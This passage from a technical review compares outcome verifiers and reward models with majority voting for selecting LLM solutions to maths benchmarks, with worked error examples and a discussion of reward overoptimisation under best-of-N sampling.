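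Training a model to overrule wrong majorities works better when the training data includes some cases where the majority is right. In *The Majority is not always right*, Zhao, Aggarwal and colleagues (2025) used reinforcement learning to train a small model that reads eight solutions and writes a final one, which need not match any of them. After training on wrong-majority cases alone, it scored 46.1% on AIME 2025 problems, barely above the plain vote's 45.9%. Adding 5% to 50% as many right-majority cases as wrong-majority ones raised the score to between 48.7% and 50.0%. Adding all the available right-majority cases, 2.7 for every wrong-majority one, gave only 46.7%. The gains were largest when the most common answer had only a few of the eight votes. When most of the solutions agreed, the model did about as well as the vote.

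## Outcome verifiers against majority voting on mathematics benchmarks

Cobbe and colleagues did not compare their verifier with majority voting. DeepMind's follow-up made that comparison a year later. Since then, verifiers have clearly beaten majority voting in some comparisons and clearly lost to it in others.

### Grade-school problems in 2022

Uesato and colleagues sampled 96 solutions to each GSM8K test problem from each of several versions of a 70-billion-parameter language model. For each version, they compared a plain majority vote with a vote weighted by an ORM's scores. The "few-shot" version had five worked examples in its prompt and no further training. They fine-tuned another version on human-written solutions. The rest also went through reinforcement learning, in which the model generated many solutions and was then trained on those that reached the right answer or that the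 ORM scored highest. The table gives the percentage of final answers that were wrong.

| Generator | One temperature-zero solution | Majority vote | Vote weighted by ORM | Net share of the vote's errors removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Few-shot | 54.3 | 41.4 | 27.8 | 33% |
| Few-shot, then trained on right answers | 36.4 | 23.8 | 16.6 | 30% |
| Few-shot, then trained on the ORM's choices | 31.5 | 18.8 | 13.8 | 27% |
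| Fine-tuned | 41.1 | 22.3 | 14.8 | 34% |
| Fine-tuned, then trained on right answers | 35.0 | 20.2 | 14.2 | 30% |
| Fine-tuned, then trained on the ORM's choices | 31.2 | 17.8 | 12.7 | 29% |

The paper's table of decoding methods gives 14.1% for the fine-tuned generator, while this table gives 14.8%. The 14.1% is probably a copying error, because it matches the result for the paper's process reward model, and both the main results table and the text give 14.8% for the ORM.

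Over the whole test set, the ORM added about 180 correct answers for the few-shot generator and about 100 for the fine-tuned one, gains far too large to be chance. As the generator improved, the gain shrank from 13.6 points to about 5, but the ORM still removed roughly 30% of the majority vote's errors. The reinforcement learning results may slightly overstate the ORM's benefit, because Uesato and colleagues picked the best of five training rounds by test error, using the weighted vote where they had a verifier.

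These error rates are far above those of current models, so the proportions are more likely to carry over than the percentages.

The ORM also improved the working that came with the right answers. The bad-step rates given earlier for the fine-tuned generator, 11.4% with the vote and 4.4% with the ORM, come from two raters who checked 200 right-answer solutions from each system and often disagreed. The rate falls whether a bad step counts only when both raters marked it (from 4.8% to 0.6%) or when at least one did (from 18.0% to 8.3%).

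Part of this improvement does not depend on the ORM overruling the majority answer. After a plain vote, the system returned a random solution from those with the winning answer, while the ORM system returned the one it scored highest. Multiplying the rates together gives a right answer with sound working on about 69% of questions under the vote and about 81% with the ORM. The improvement was smaller for the few-shot generator trained on right answers, where the share of faulty solutions fell from 19.8% to 12.4%.

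### Competition problems and fresh exams in 2023

On harder problems the ORM's lead nearly disappeared. Lightman and colleagues sampled 1,860 solutions to each of 500 MATH problems from a generator built on the base GPT-4 model. Majority voting got 69.6% of the problems right, and choosing the solution that the ORM scored highest got 72.4%, a net difference of 14 problems, or about 9% of the vote's errors. The lead is less certain than the narrow bands around the curves in their plot suggest, because the bands show how much the results vary between draws of solutions but not how much they would vary with a different 500 problems.

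The ORM missed correct answers that were among the solutions it scored. The paper's process reward model reached 78.2% by selecting from the same solutions.

Lightman and colleagues then tried both methods on exams published after GPT-4's training data was collected, using 100 solutions per question. These included Advanced Placement (AP) exams, which test US high-school students on university-level courses, and the AMC 10 and 12, which are mathematics competitions.

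| Exam | Questions | Majority vote | ORM's top choice | ORM's gain or loss in questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AP Calculus | 45 | 80.0% | 68.9% | −5 |
| AP Chemistry | 60 | 71.7% | 68.9% | −1 or −2 |
| AP Physics | 45 | 82.2% | 77.8% | −2 |
| AMC 10 and 12 | 84 | 32.8% | 49.1% | about +14 |
| All | 234 | 61.3% | 63.8% | +5 or +6 |

The chemistry figure for the ORM may be a misprint, since it repeats the calculus figure and the rows don't quite average to the printed total. A chemistry score of 70.0%, or 42 questions out of 60, would make the average match. The ORM lost narrowly on chemistry with either figure.

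The ORM's overall lead comes entirely from the AMC. One explanation is that overruling the vote helps where the vote is usually wrong. On the AMC, the vote missed about 56 of 84 questions, which left many errors to correct and few right answers to overturn. On the three AP exams together, it got 116 of 150 right, so careless overrides did much more harm.

The exams also differ in how closely they resemble the ORM's training problems. MATH draws on past AMC papers and has no calculus, chemistry or physics. The ORM may have done well on the AMC because it was trained on very similar problems.

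Comparing these results with the MATH result helps separate the two explanations. MATH and the AMC both cover familiar material, but the ORM gained 2.8 points on MATH, where the vote was right 69.6% of the time, and 16.3 points on the AMC, where the vote was right 32.8% of the time. That supports the explanation based on difficulty. On AP Chemistry, the ORM did worse than the vote, even though the vote's accuracy of 71.7% was close to its accuracy on MATH, which suggests that familiarity matters too.

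This evidence is weak, especially for the AP exams. Even if the two methods differed on only the five calculus questions that the ORM lost, a 5–0 split would happen by chance about 6% of the time. The AMC gap is harder to dismiss. Lightman and colleagues used the ORM only for best-of-100 selection, and a weighted vote might have kept some of the correct majority answers on the AP exams.

### Small verifiers for reasoning models

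More recent studies use harder tests and generators that reason at length before answering. The most common test is AIME, which has 30 problems a year. Others include LiveBench Math, a regularly updated set of mathematics problems, and GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. Montgomery and colleagues paired their 1.5-billion-parameter verifier with DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, a generator about 20 times its size, and drew 32 solutions per problem.

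| | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | LiveBench Math | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single solution | 67.0% | 51.9% | 62.1% | 56.9% |
| Majority vote | 83.4% | 66.6% | 67.0% | 63.5% |
| Verifier's top choice | 79.1% | 60.8% | 64.1% | 63.9% |
| Weighted vote | 85.6% | 68.8% | 67.5% | 65.0% |
| Pessimistic rule | 85.5% | 69.1% | 67.8% | 65.6% |

The verifier alone did worse than majority voting on all three mathematics tests, but both rules that combined its scores with votes did better than majority voting on all four tests. The 2.2-point gain on AIME is two-thirds of one problem. Montgomery and colleagues averaged over 1,000 draws from a larger pool of solutions, so the gain is reliable for those 30 problems, but another year's problems could give a different result. At some other batch sizes, the lead on AIME 2025 reached 5.1 points. Scoring the 32 solutions took 2% as much computation as writing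 them.

Using a verifier can also give much worse results than a plain majority vote. Zhao and colleagues used the 7-billion-parameter AceMath reward model to score eight solutions per problem from two Qwen3 models. The problems came from two years each of AIME and HMMT, a competition run by Harvard and MIT students. The reward model did worse than the plain vote on every test with both generators, whether the researchers took its top choice or used its scores to weight the votes. With the 8-billion-parameter generator on HMMT 2025, the plain vote scored 56.4%, the top choice 44.2% and the weighted vote 36.1%.

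It is strange for a weighted vote to do worse than both of the methods it combines. AceMath was trained on pairs, so its scores have no fixed zero. If many scores were negative and were summed unchanged, each additional solution with a negative score would have lowered its answer's total, with popular answers penalized most. That mistake in using the scores would explain the weighted vote's result, but not why choosing the top-scored solution also lost to majority voting. AceMath is older than Qwen3, so it can't have trained on solutions from these generators, whereas Montgomery and colleagues' training data included solutions from the generator they tested.

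With a stronger generator, even a good verifier has little left to correct. *Incentivizing Agentic Reasoning in LLM Judges via Tool-Integrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) tested judges trained with reinforcement learning to write and run code while assessing solutions. Given 16 solutions to each problem from Qwen3-32B, majority voting solved 26 of the 30 problems on AIME 2024 and 24 of the 30 on AIME 2025. Judges with 4 and 8 billion parameters that rated each solution separately, and used a vote to settle ties between top-rated solutions, solved 26 on AIME 2024 and 25 on AIME 2025. Judges of the same sizes that compared all the solutions at once did worse than voting, solving 24 on AIME 2024 and 22 or 23 on AIME 2025. These differences of one or two problems are too small to rank the methods, but they show there was little to gain over voting.

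### One model that solves and checks

A separate verifier takes memory and needs its own training run. Reinforcement learning already produces many solutions labeled right or wrong, and most current methods discard them after updating the generator. Sareen, Moss and colleagues (2025), in *Putting the Value Back in RL*, used these solutions to train the same model as a verifier. After each solution, the model answers "Is this solution correct?" with one word, and the probability it gives to "Yes" becomes the score. They call the result a generative verifier, but it works as an ORM because it writes no reasoning before its verdict and learns only from final answers.

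Training maximizes the usual reinforcement-learning objective plus λ times the verification objective. Raising λ improves verification but can make the model worse at solving problems. When the training method was GRPO, raising λ increased verification accuracy from about 50% (no better than guessing) to 80%, but problem-solving accuracy fell from about 54% to 35%. When it was Leave-One-Out PPO, the model solved problems best at λ = 1, where it also verified well.

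Sareen and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on MATH and tested it on AIME 2024. With eight or more solutions per problem, the weighted vote beat both the plain vote and the top-scored solution (best-of-N). They report the same ordering in the main text for R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a model that reasons at length. In an appendix, however, they name best-of-N as the best rule for that model, so it is unclear which rule suits it.

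Their headline gain of over 20% on MATH is over ordinary reinforcement learning, not majority voting. In a more relevant test in an appendix, the trained verifier scored solutions from the original Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, before any reinforcement learning. Weighting the votes by its scores beat plain majority voting by 5%. With many samples, this brought the original model close to the trained one, even though its accuracy on a single try was about 25 points lower.

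Bondarenko, Hehn and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Reasoning on the Edge*, reduced the computing resources needed even further, because their models have to run on phones. They added a single linear layer to a version of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with weights compressed to 4 bits. After each solution, the system adds a short prompt asking whether the solution is correct, and the layer converts the model's internal state at the last token into a score between 0 and 1. The phone reuses the intermediate results from generating the solution, so it doesn't have to process the solution again. They trained the layer on 16 solutions to each of about 7,300 MATH training problems, with each solution labelled by its final answer.

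| Solutions per problem | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote, MATH-500 | 70.0% | 75.1% | 76.6% | 77.5% |
| Weighted vote, MATH-500 | 72.7% | 76.1% | 77.5% | 78.2% |

The gain is largest with two solutions because majority voting cannot choose between them when they disagree. The verifier only breaks ties there, since no majority exists to overrule. With eight solutions, the gain is 0.7 points, or between three and four problems out of 500. Bondarenko and colleagues describe their improvement as 10%, but that is relative to the 71.0% accuracy of one temperature-zero solution, and majority voting accounts for most of it. The verifier with six solutions does as well as majority voting with eight. Generating two fewer solutions is worthwhile on a phone, where the extra check adds about one token per solution.

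### Solutions in several languages

All of these verifiers choose among solutions that tend to share the same mistakes. *Best-of-L* (Rajaee, Choenni and colleagues, 2026) tried to vary the mistakes by having the generator solve each problem in eight languages. The experiments used MGSM, a translated set of GSM8K problems, and six generators with 3 to 8 billion parameters. The verifier was a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model trained on about 88,000 solutions, half of them correct, to translated GSM8K training problems.

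They compared using eight solutions in one language, with results averaged over the eight languages, to using one solution in each language. In both cases, they also compared the verifier's top choice with a plain majority vote.

| Generator | One language: vote | One language: ORM | Eight languages: vote | Eight languages: ORM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aya-Expanse-8B | 58.3% | 73.3% | 79.7% | 83.2% |
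| Llama-3.1-8B | 71.6% | 76.2% | 73.4% | 84.0% |
| Ministral-8B | 70.3% | 76.4% | 78.1% | 87.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 74.4% | 81.3% | 84.4% | 92.4% |
| Phi-3-7B | 74.2% | 79.5% | 89.1% | 92.8% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 63.0% | 70.3% | 68.8% | 77.2% |

The ORM beat the vote in all twelve comparisons. Rajaee and colleagues emphasize a gain of more than 15% over voting, but this compares the last column with the first, so it combines two effects. Averaged over the six generators, the gap is 17.6 points, of which 10.3 come from spreading the vote across languages and 7.3 from replacing that vote with the ORM. The 15-point gain for Aya-Expanse in one language is probably too high, because its vote was less accurate than its average single answer (63.4%), which is unusual.

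Mixing languages helps most when the generator would otherwise use a language it handles badly. Eight solutions in English were still better than one in each language, although the mixture was better when the budget was only a few solutions. MGSM includes translations of its problems, but a working system would have to translate each new problem and could introduce errors.

### Weaver's thirty-three weak verifiers

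Combining several poor verifiers can also produce a better one. *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers* (Saad-Falcon, Buchanan and colleagues, 2025) introduced Weaver, a system built from 33 open models, some of them reward models and others general models prompted to act as judges. Llama 3.3 70B wrote 100 solutions to each problem.

| Method | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|
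| Single solution | 78.0% | 42.9% |
| Majority vote | 83.0% | 47.4% |
| Top-ranked reward model | 78.2% | 49.7% |
| Average of ten top-ranked reward models | 75.4% | 41.3% |
| Weaver | 93.4% | 72.1% |
| At least one right solution | 98.6% | 81.0% |

On MATH-500, the reward model with the highest score on a public leaderboard did no better than picking one solution at random, and averaging ten leading models did worse. Weaver uses weights to combine scores and chooses the solution with the best combined score, without counting votes. It made about 60% fewer errors than majority voting.

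The weights depend on how accurate each verifier is, which Weaver estimates almost entirely without an answer key. It first turns every score into a yes-or-no verdict and drops the verifiers that look uninformative. Let π be the share of solutions that are right, and let dᵢ be the rate at which verifier i approves right solutions minus the rate at which it approves wrong ones. If the verifiers err independently of one another, then for any two of them

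covariance of verdicts i and j = π(1 − π) × dᵢ × dⱼ.

The covariance measures how much more often two verifiers approve the same solution than they would by chance, and calculating it requires only their verdicts. Two accurate verifiers will agree often, while a useless one will agree with the others only by chance. Three or more verifiers give enough equations to solve for each d. Weaver needs labels only to estimate π, for which Saad-Falcon and colleagues used 1% of the questions. Each approval then multiplies the odds that a solution is right by that verifier's likelihood ratio.

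The independence assumption is doubtful, because verifiers trained on similar data will miss similar mistakes. Saad-Falcon and colleagues found diminishing returns from adding verifiers, which they attribute to shared biases on hard problems. They also tried grouping questions by the proportion of correct solutions and fitting separate weights to each group, but that proportion isn't available to a working system. The main results are too favourable if they rely on this grouping.

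Some judges have as many as 72 billion parameters and could have answered the questions themselves, but the comparison doesn't include a vote among their answers. This is less of a problem in a smaller version that used Llama 3.1 8B as the generator and no verifier above 8 billion parameters. There, Weaver raised accuracy on MATH-500 from 69.0% with majority voting to 80.0%.

Running 33 models on 100 solutions takes a lot of compute, so Saad-Falcon and colleagues trained a single verifier with 400 million parameters to predict Weaver's combined score. It kept 98.7% of Weaver's accuracy and cut the compute needed for verification by up to 99.97%. They trained it on 80% of each benchmark's questions and tested it on the rest, so the training questions were very similar to the test questions. Weaver did poorly on problems from the AIMO 2024 competition, where few of the solutions were right.

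### Generator strength, difficulty and familiar problems

Trained verifiers, like prompted ones, have fewer errors to correct when the generator is strong. Uesato and colleagues' ORM removed 30% of the majority vote's errors on GSM8K. If an ORM did the same for Qwen3-32B's vote on AIME 2024, it would raise the score by about one problem.

Harder problems leave more errors to correct, but they don't guarantee a larger gain. In Montgomery and colleagues' tests, the majority vote was wrong twice as often on LiveBench Math as on AIME 2024, yet the weighted vote gained only 0.5 points over it on LiveBench Math, compared with 2.2 on AIME 2024. Majority voting improved on a single solution by only 5 points on LiveBench Math, compared with 16 on AIME 2024, so the generator probably kept repeating the same answers and gave the verifier less to choose from. Harder problems can also increase the losses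 from a poor verifier. With the larger Qwen3 generator, AceMath's weighted vote scored 4.6 points below the plain vote on AIME 2024 and 20.2 below it on HMMT 2025.

The verifiers that beat majority voting most clearly had trained on problems much like the test problems. Uesato and colleagues trained and tested on GSM8K, and Rajaee and colleagues did the same with translations of it. Training on solutions from the same generator seems to matter less, at least when the problems are familiar. In the multilingual study, three of the six generators had supplied none of the verifier's training data. With eight languages, the ORM beat the vote by an average of 7.2 points for those three generators and 7.4 points for the others.

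A verifier can, however, help on unfamiliar problems. Montgomery and colleagues trained their verifier only on mathematics, yet its weighted vote gained 1.5 points on GPQA's biology, physics and chemistry questions, three times its gain on LiveBench Math.

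## Individual problems: correct minorities found and convincing errors missed

A benchmark average combines problems where most solutions were right with problems where most were wrong. It can therefore hide how often a verifier finds a correct answer that the majority missed, and how often it rejects a correct answer that the majority found. *Inverse Reasoning Models for Efficient Post-Training and Verification from Answer-Only Data* (Korman, 2026) reports results for the two groups separately.

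### When correct solutions are a minority

Korman's generator was Qwen3-0.6B, a very small open model. After reinforcement learning had stopped improving it, Korman had it write 32 solutions to each training problem and sorted them by final answer. Korman then trained a copy of the generator, called an inverse model in the paper, to predict the chain of thought from the problem and the final answer.

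Its training loss has two parts. The first rewards the inverse model for giving high probability to the reasoning in correct solutions. On its own, this didn't work well, because the model tended to ignore the answer, which is only a few tokens long. The second part therefore compares correct and wrong solutions to the same problem:

max(1 − (ℓ₊ − ℓ₋), 0).

Here ℓ₊ is the average log-probability per token that the inverse model gives to the correct solutions, and ℓ₋ is the same average for the wrong ones. The penalty is zero when ℓ₊ exceeds ℓ₋ by at least 1.

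At test time, the inverse model takes the problem and a candidate's own final answer, then scores how probable the candidate's reasoning is given both. This takes a single pass and no answer key. Like a standard ORM, the inverse model learns only from final-answer labels. But its score is an average log-probability, which can rank candidates without measuring how likely any of them is to be right.

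Korman tested the inverse model by picking the solution it scored highest out of 32 for each problem. The comparison covers only problems with at least one right and one wrong solution, since every selection method gets the same result on the others. On 472 such GSM8K problems, the inverse model was right 76.5% of the time and the majority vote 75.4%, a difference within the noise. The table splits these problems by whether fewer than half of the solutions were correct. It also covers Countdown, a puzzle about combining four given numbers to reach a target.

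| Problems | Number | Inverse model | Majority vote | Random solution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, correct minority | 141 | 38.3% | 19.3% | 21.7% |
| GSM8K, correct majority | 331 | 92.7% | 99.7% | 84.8% |
| Countdown, correct minority | 1,387 | 92.9% | 38.8% | 19.6% |
| Countdown, correct majority | 2,096 | 99.5% | 99.1% | 81.6% |

On the GSM8K problems with a correct minority, the inverse model solved about 54 and the vote about 27. On those with a correct majority, the model solved about 307 and the vote about 330. The model's gain of about 27 problems in the first group and loss of about 23 in the second almost cancel out overall.

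The inverse model gained 19 points on correct-minority problems and lost 7 on correct-majority ones. At these rates, it beats the vote only if there are fewer than about 2.7 correct-majority problems for every correct-minority one. The ratio in this test was 2.3. A somewhat better generator would probably have raised the ratio past the break-even point, unless the inverse model improved too.

The vote can be right even when only a minority of solutions are correct. It solved 27 of the 141 problems because the wrong solutions were scattered across different answers. Only some of the remaining 114 had confidently wrong majorities, and Korman doesn't separate these from problems where a wrong answer won with just a few votes.

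The Countdown results look much better, but they are less informative about overruling a vote in ordinary mathematics. A Countdown answer is a full arithmetic expression, which reveals most of the solution, whereas a GSM8K answer is a single number. A short program could also check a Countdown answer perfectly by evaluating the expression and confirming that it uses each number once.

Results from Zhao and colleagues also suggest that a verifier helps more when correct solutions are rare. They used the 72-billion-parameter AceMath reward model to choose among eight solutions from Qwen3-1.7B to each AIME 2024 problem. With Qwen's long reasoning switched off, only 11.8% of individual solutions were correct, and the reward model reached 26.3% accuracy, compared with 18.1% for majority voting. When long reasoning was on, 50.9% were correct, and the reward model's accuracy of 56.6% was below the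 67.9% from majority voting. Rarity may not be the only reason, because the shorter solutions may have been more like the ones AceMath was trained on.

### A correct solution found among 1,860

Lightman and colleagues give twelve example solutions to show what their PRM accepted and rejected. An ORM, which isn't trained on labels for individual steps, might have judged them differently.

The most striking success is a problem that asks for the value of tan 100° + 4 sin 100°. Only 0.1% of the generator's solutions were right, or about two in a batch of 1,860, yet the solution that the PRM ranked highest was correct. It begins by putting both terms over cos 100° and using the identity 2 sin θ cos θ = sin 2θ:

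tan 100° + 4 sin 100° = (sin 100° + 2 sin 200°) / cos 100°.

It then rewrites the large angles as small ones, using sin 200° = −sin 20°, sin 100° = cos 10° and cos 100° = −sin 10°. This gives

(2 sin 20° − cos 10°) / sin 10°.

The last step is to treat 20° as 30° − 10°, so that 2 sin 20° becomes cos 10° − √3 sin 10°. The cos 10° terms cancel, and the answer is −√3.

Lightman and colleagues explain that most attempts fail because it is hard to tell which identities will help. Once the identities are chosen, each line just applies a textbook formula. Checking the steps is much easier than finding them, so a verifier can recognise a correct solution that the generator almost never writes.

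The selection rule also mattered. Lightman and colleagues returned the single highest-scored solution, so a correct answer needed only one solution with the top score. In a vote weighted by score, two correct solutions could contribute at most 2, and they would have lost to 300 solutions that shared a wrong answer and averaged a score of 0.01, for a total of 3.

Another problem appears twice, with a correct solution that the PRM ranked first and with another that it correctly identified as wrong. The task is to find the odd number t between 0 and 23 for which t(t + 2) leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 23. Only 5.8% of solutions reached the correct answer, which is 17, since 17 × 19 = 323 is 1 more than 14 × 23.

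The correct solution rearranges the condition so that (t + 1)² must leave a remainder of 2, then tries values. The value 5² = 25 works, but it gives t = 4, which is even, so the solution uses the other square root to get t = 17. The wrong solution replaces t(t − 21) with t(1 − 21) and concludes that t = 1. It ends with an incorrect check, which gives 1 × 3 a remainder of 1 instead of 3. The PRM caught the false algebra despite this check.

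Catching an error doesn't always improve on majority voting. In another example, the PRM rejected a solution that miscalculated a class's average test score as 83.33 instead of 84. The generator solved that problem 93.5% of the time, so a vote would almost certainly have returned the right answer anyway.

### Four errors that the verifier accepted

The PRM missed an error in a solution to the following probability problem. Alice and Bob each have a bag containing one ball of each of five colours. Alice moves a random ball into Bob's bag, then Bob moves a random ball back into hers. The task is to find the probability that the two bags end up with the same contents.

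This happens when Bob returns a ball of the colour that Alice moved. His bag then holds six balls, two of them that colour, so the probability is 2/6 = 1/3. The solution that the PRM accepted is right that the two draws can happen in 5 × 6 = 30 ways. But it counts only five ways to exchange balls of the same colour, one for each colour, and answers 5/30 = 1/6. Bob can return either of the two balls of the colour Alice moved, so 5 × 2 = 10 of the 30 ways are favourable.

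The PRM accepted three other wrong solutions in the same set of examples.

| Problem | Solutions that were right | Accepted answer | Right answer | Mistake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two bags of balls | 18.5% | 1/6 | 1/3 | Overlooks Bob's choice between two balls |
| Dogs reassigned between two walkers | 17.6% | 2 | 5 | Moves a term across an equation but also leaves it where it was |
| Number of repeating digits in 31/11111 | 13.4% | 3 | 5 | Leaves two zeros out of the repeating block 00279 |
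| Sum of three terms in a repeating sequence | 9.1% | 317 | 898 | Says the sequence repeats every 12 terms instead of every 10 |

Checking the answer would easily expose some of these mistakes. In the dog-walking problem, two ways of reassigning dogs should give the same ratio of pay. The accepted answer, 2, gives ratios of 2 and 1.8, while the right answer, 5, gives 3 both times. The sequence solution lists 14 terms, and the eleventh is the same as the first, which shows that the sequence repeats after 10 terms.

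Most of the errors that the PRM caught were in lines that are false whatever comes before them. One solution factorised x⁴ + 4 as (x² + 2)(x² − 2), which equals x⁴ − 4. Another divided 91 by 3 and got 31. The false algebra in the remainder problem is of the same kind. In all four wrong solutions that the PRM accepted, the faulty line looks reasonable alone and conflicts only with something earlier. This suggests that the PRM was better at judging a line by itself than at comparing it with the rest of the solution. However, it also caught the class-average error, which can be found only by comparing the faulty line with the one before it, and eight selected examples are too few to establish a pattern.

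These cases also don't prove that the majority answer was wrong. Lightman and colleagues report that only 18.5% of solutions to the two-bags problem were right, but they don't give the vote count for each wrong answer. If the other 81.5% were spread thinly across many answers, the right answer, 1/3, would have won the vote. Khanbayov and Kurban found that when a wrong answer won in their experiments, it typically made up two thirds to three quarters of the wrong solutions. If that held here, 1/6 or some other wrong answer would have had more than half the votes. But their figure comes from different models and includes only problems where the vote was wrong, so it can't show that the vote was wrong on this one.

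The examples also can't show how often the PRM succeeds or fails. Lightman and colleagues describe the successes as cherry-picked. They say the PRM "regularly" finds correct solutions to problems that the generator solves only a few percent of the time, but they don't give a rate. A larger test in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* suggests that convincing errors are common. Of 11,015 wrong answers to MATH-500 problems, a third were accepted by at least six of eight language-model judges. The judges were general models prompted to judge solutions, so the rate for a trained verifier could be quite different.

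### What an outcome verifier marked down

An actual outcome verifier, with 175 billion parameters, scored the five colour-coded solutions from Cobbe and colleagues.

In the solution with the $64 spending error, the reward model assigned a high probability to the answer being wrong once it had processed the mistaken total. Its training labels never showed where mistakes were, but it had apparently learned which statements tend to lead to wrong answers.

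The verifier also marked down a right answer reached by faulty reasoning. Marking down such solutions makes the returned reasoning more trustworthy, but can make the final answer less accurate. If the only solutions that reach the right answer do so by luck, a verifier that detects their faults will score a wrong answer higher.

The verifier also rejected one correct solution. Cobbe and colleagues suspect that it failed to distinguish "4 times" from "4 potatoes" in the problem. In the fifth example, it accepted a solution that used the right numbers and operation but subtracted 400 from the price of a diamond jewel instead of a gold one. Cobbe and colleagues say that verifiers occasionally make mistakes in matching numbers to objects.

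Their paper also includes problems where the solution with the highest score was wrong. In one, Bob spends $27,000 on books for three schools, and 100 books cost $500. The correct answer is 1,800 books per school. The 6B verifier chose a solution that divided 27,000 by 500 to get 54, treated this as 54 books instead of 54 lots of 100, and answered 18 per school. The 6B generator made the same mistake when it answered once at temperature zero. The generator and verifier seem to share this error, and Cobbe and colleagues usually trained the verifier from a copy of the generator. But they don't show the other 99 candidates, so the verifier may not have had a right answer to choose.

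The 6B verifier also chose a solution that should have been easy to reject. In this problem, two people divide $100, and one gets four times as much as the other. The chosen solution gives the larger share as $400, which is more than the total. The 175B system returned the correct answer, $80. The 6B verifier's mistake fits Cobbe and colleagues' suspicion that their verifiers often relied on coarse heuristics.

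### Quoting the decisive clause and still missing it

A checker can also fail when the problem states the relevant fact. Agrawal and colleagues altered problems so that a familiar method would lead to a known wrong answer, which they call a trap. In one, Sara earns $4 for each time she mows the lawn after the first four. If she mows x ≥ 4 times, she earns 4(x − 4) dollars. The trap solution uses 4x, which includes the four unpaid mowings.

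When the generator checked this solution, it copied the clause about the first four times verbatim, then marked 4x as matching the clause and labeled the solution correct. Under this solution, Sara would get $40 for ten mowings instead of $24.

The same thing happened with a relay race problem in which Agrawal and colleagues shortened the first leg to 380 metres but left the runners' times unchanged. The trap solution adjusts the first runner's time to suit the shorter distance. The self-checker correctly wrote that the runner covers 380 metres in 60 seconds, but still approved the adjustment. It even generated an argument for the trap solution when comparing the solutions.

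Most of the self-checks that Agrawal and colleagues sampled failed in the same way. Asking a weak checker to quote its evidence makes the failure easier for a person to see, but doesn't prevent it. The checker also has to work out what the quoted clause implies for the calculation, and there it seems to repeat the mistake it made when solving the problem.

A stronger checker, gpt-oss-120b, did much better with the same instructions. It examined 45 trap solutions to GSM8K problems and 43 to MATH-500 problems and didn't call any of them sound. In about three quarters of the GSM8K solutions, it correctly identified the error as a misused fact from the problem. The test favoured the model, however, because it had already solved all the altered problems.

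The traps also produced some wrong majorities. The small generators' votes were wrong in about 62 of 297 attempts at altered GSM8K problems that contained a trap designed to encourage one particular mistake. The trap answer won in 25 of those 62, so most of the wrong votes went to some other answer.

### When all 32 solutions make the same mistake

In one of Korman's examples, the confidently wrong majority was unanimous. Firefighters want to raise $6,300 and have raised $2,100 in their first three hours. The problem is to find how many hours they will need in total if they keep raising money at the same rate. They raise $700 an hour, so the answer is 9, but all 32 of the generator's solutions gave 6.

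The arithmetic in the printed solution is correct. The solution finds that $4,200 remains and divides by $700 to get 6 additional hours, but it never adds the three hours that have already passed. A verifier that checks only the calculations would find nothing wrong, and even a perfect verifier could only reject all 32 solutions, since none of them reaches the correct answer of 9.

Korman fixed this problem by fine-tuning the generator. The inverse model can write reasoning as well as score it, so Korman gave it training problems with their answers and had it write a chain of thought for each. Korman kept the chains that led the generator to the right answer and fine-tuned it on them. The firefighter problem wasn't in the training data, but the fine-tuned generator solved it at temperature zero, adding the missing three hours to reach 9.

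When Korman fine-tuned the generator only on the inverse model's reasoning, the generator's accuracy on a single try rose from 7% to 15% on the GSM8K problems it had previously solved at most a quarter of the time, but fell from 82% to 76% over the whole test set.

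## How outcome verifiers go wrong

The reward model gave a high score to the wrong solution to the two-bags problem because its faulty line looked reasonable. Most wrong solutions are less convincing, but a generator that produces thousands of solutions will eventually produce some that are just as convincing, and a system that returns the highest-scored solution tends to select them.

### Searching too hard

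As Cobbe and colleagues gave their 6B verifier more solutions to choose from, accuracy rose until there were 400 per problem and then declined. They blame "adversarial solutions that fool the verifier". These are ordinary mistakes that happen to have the features the verifier rewards, not deliberate attacks. A larger batch contains more of them.

A larger batch also contains more right solutions, so it doesn't necessarily favor the wrong ones. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* shows that as the batch grows, the chance that the top-scored solution is right approaches the share of right solutions among those with the very highest scores. How well the verifier ranks the rest stops mattering. Suppose 40% of a generator's solutions are right. If right solutions are ten times as likely as wrong ones to get the very highest scores, best-of-N accuracy approaches 87%. If wrong solutions are twice as likely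 to get those scores, it approaches 25%, which is worse than picking at random.

Lightman and colleagues sorted the MATH problems into fifths by difficulty. On the easiest fifth, even an ORM built from GPT-4 became slightly less accurate as the number of samples grew. Nearly every solution to an easy problem is right, so extra samples add little except an occasional wrong solution with a very high score. Extra samples helped most on the hardest fifth, since the generator may need many tries to write one convincing right solution. Average accuracy on a benchmark can therefore keep rising while accuracy on easy problems falls. Lightman and colleagues' process reward model did not become less accurate on the easy problems.

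How soon the decline starts depends on the reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) studied models of human preferences, with a separate "gold" reward model standing in for people so that the researchers could measure the true reward. For best-of-N, the true reward followed the curve

d(α − βd), where d = √(ln N − (N − 1)/N).

Here d measures how far the selection has moved from a random pick. The reward climbs until d reaches α/(2β), then falls. Both α and β change smoothly with the reward model's size, so researchers can predict the peak for sizes they haven't tried.

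The decline is gentle at first because d grows very slowly with the number of samples, from 2.23 at 400 samples to 2.66 at 3,200. If Cobbe and colleagues' verifier had followed this curve and peaked at 400 samples, it would have lost only about 4% of its gain by 3,200.

More training data raises the peak, but not by much. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) trained reward models on 600 to 300,000 comparisons and fitted the peak gain as a constant plus a multiple of √(log n), where n is the number of comparisons. Over that 500-fold range, √(log n) grows by only 40%. Both studies measure preference scores, so the exact curves may not hold for answers graded right or wrong.

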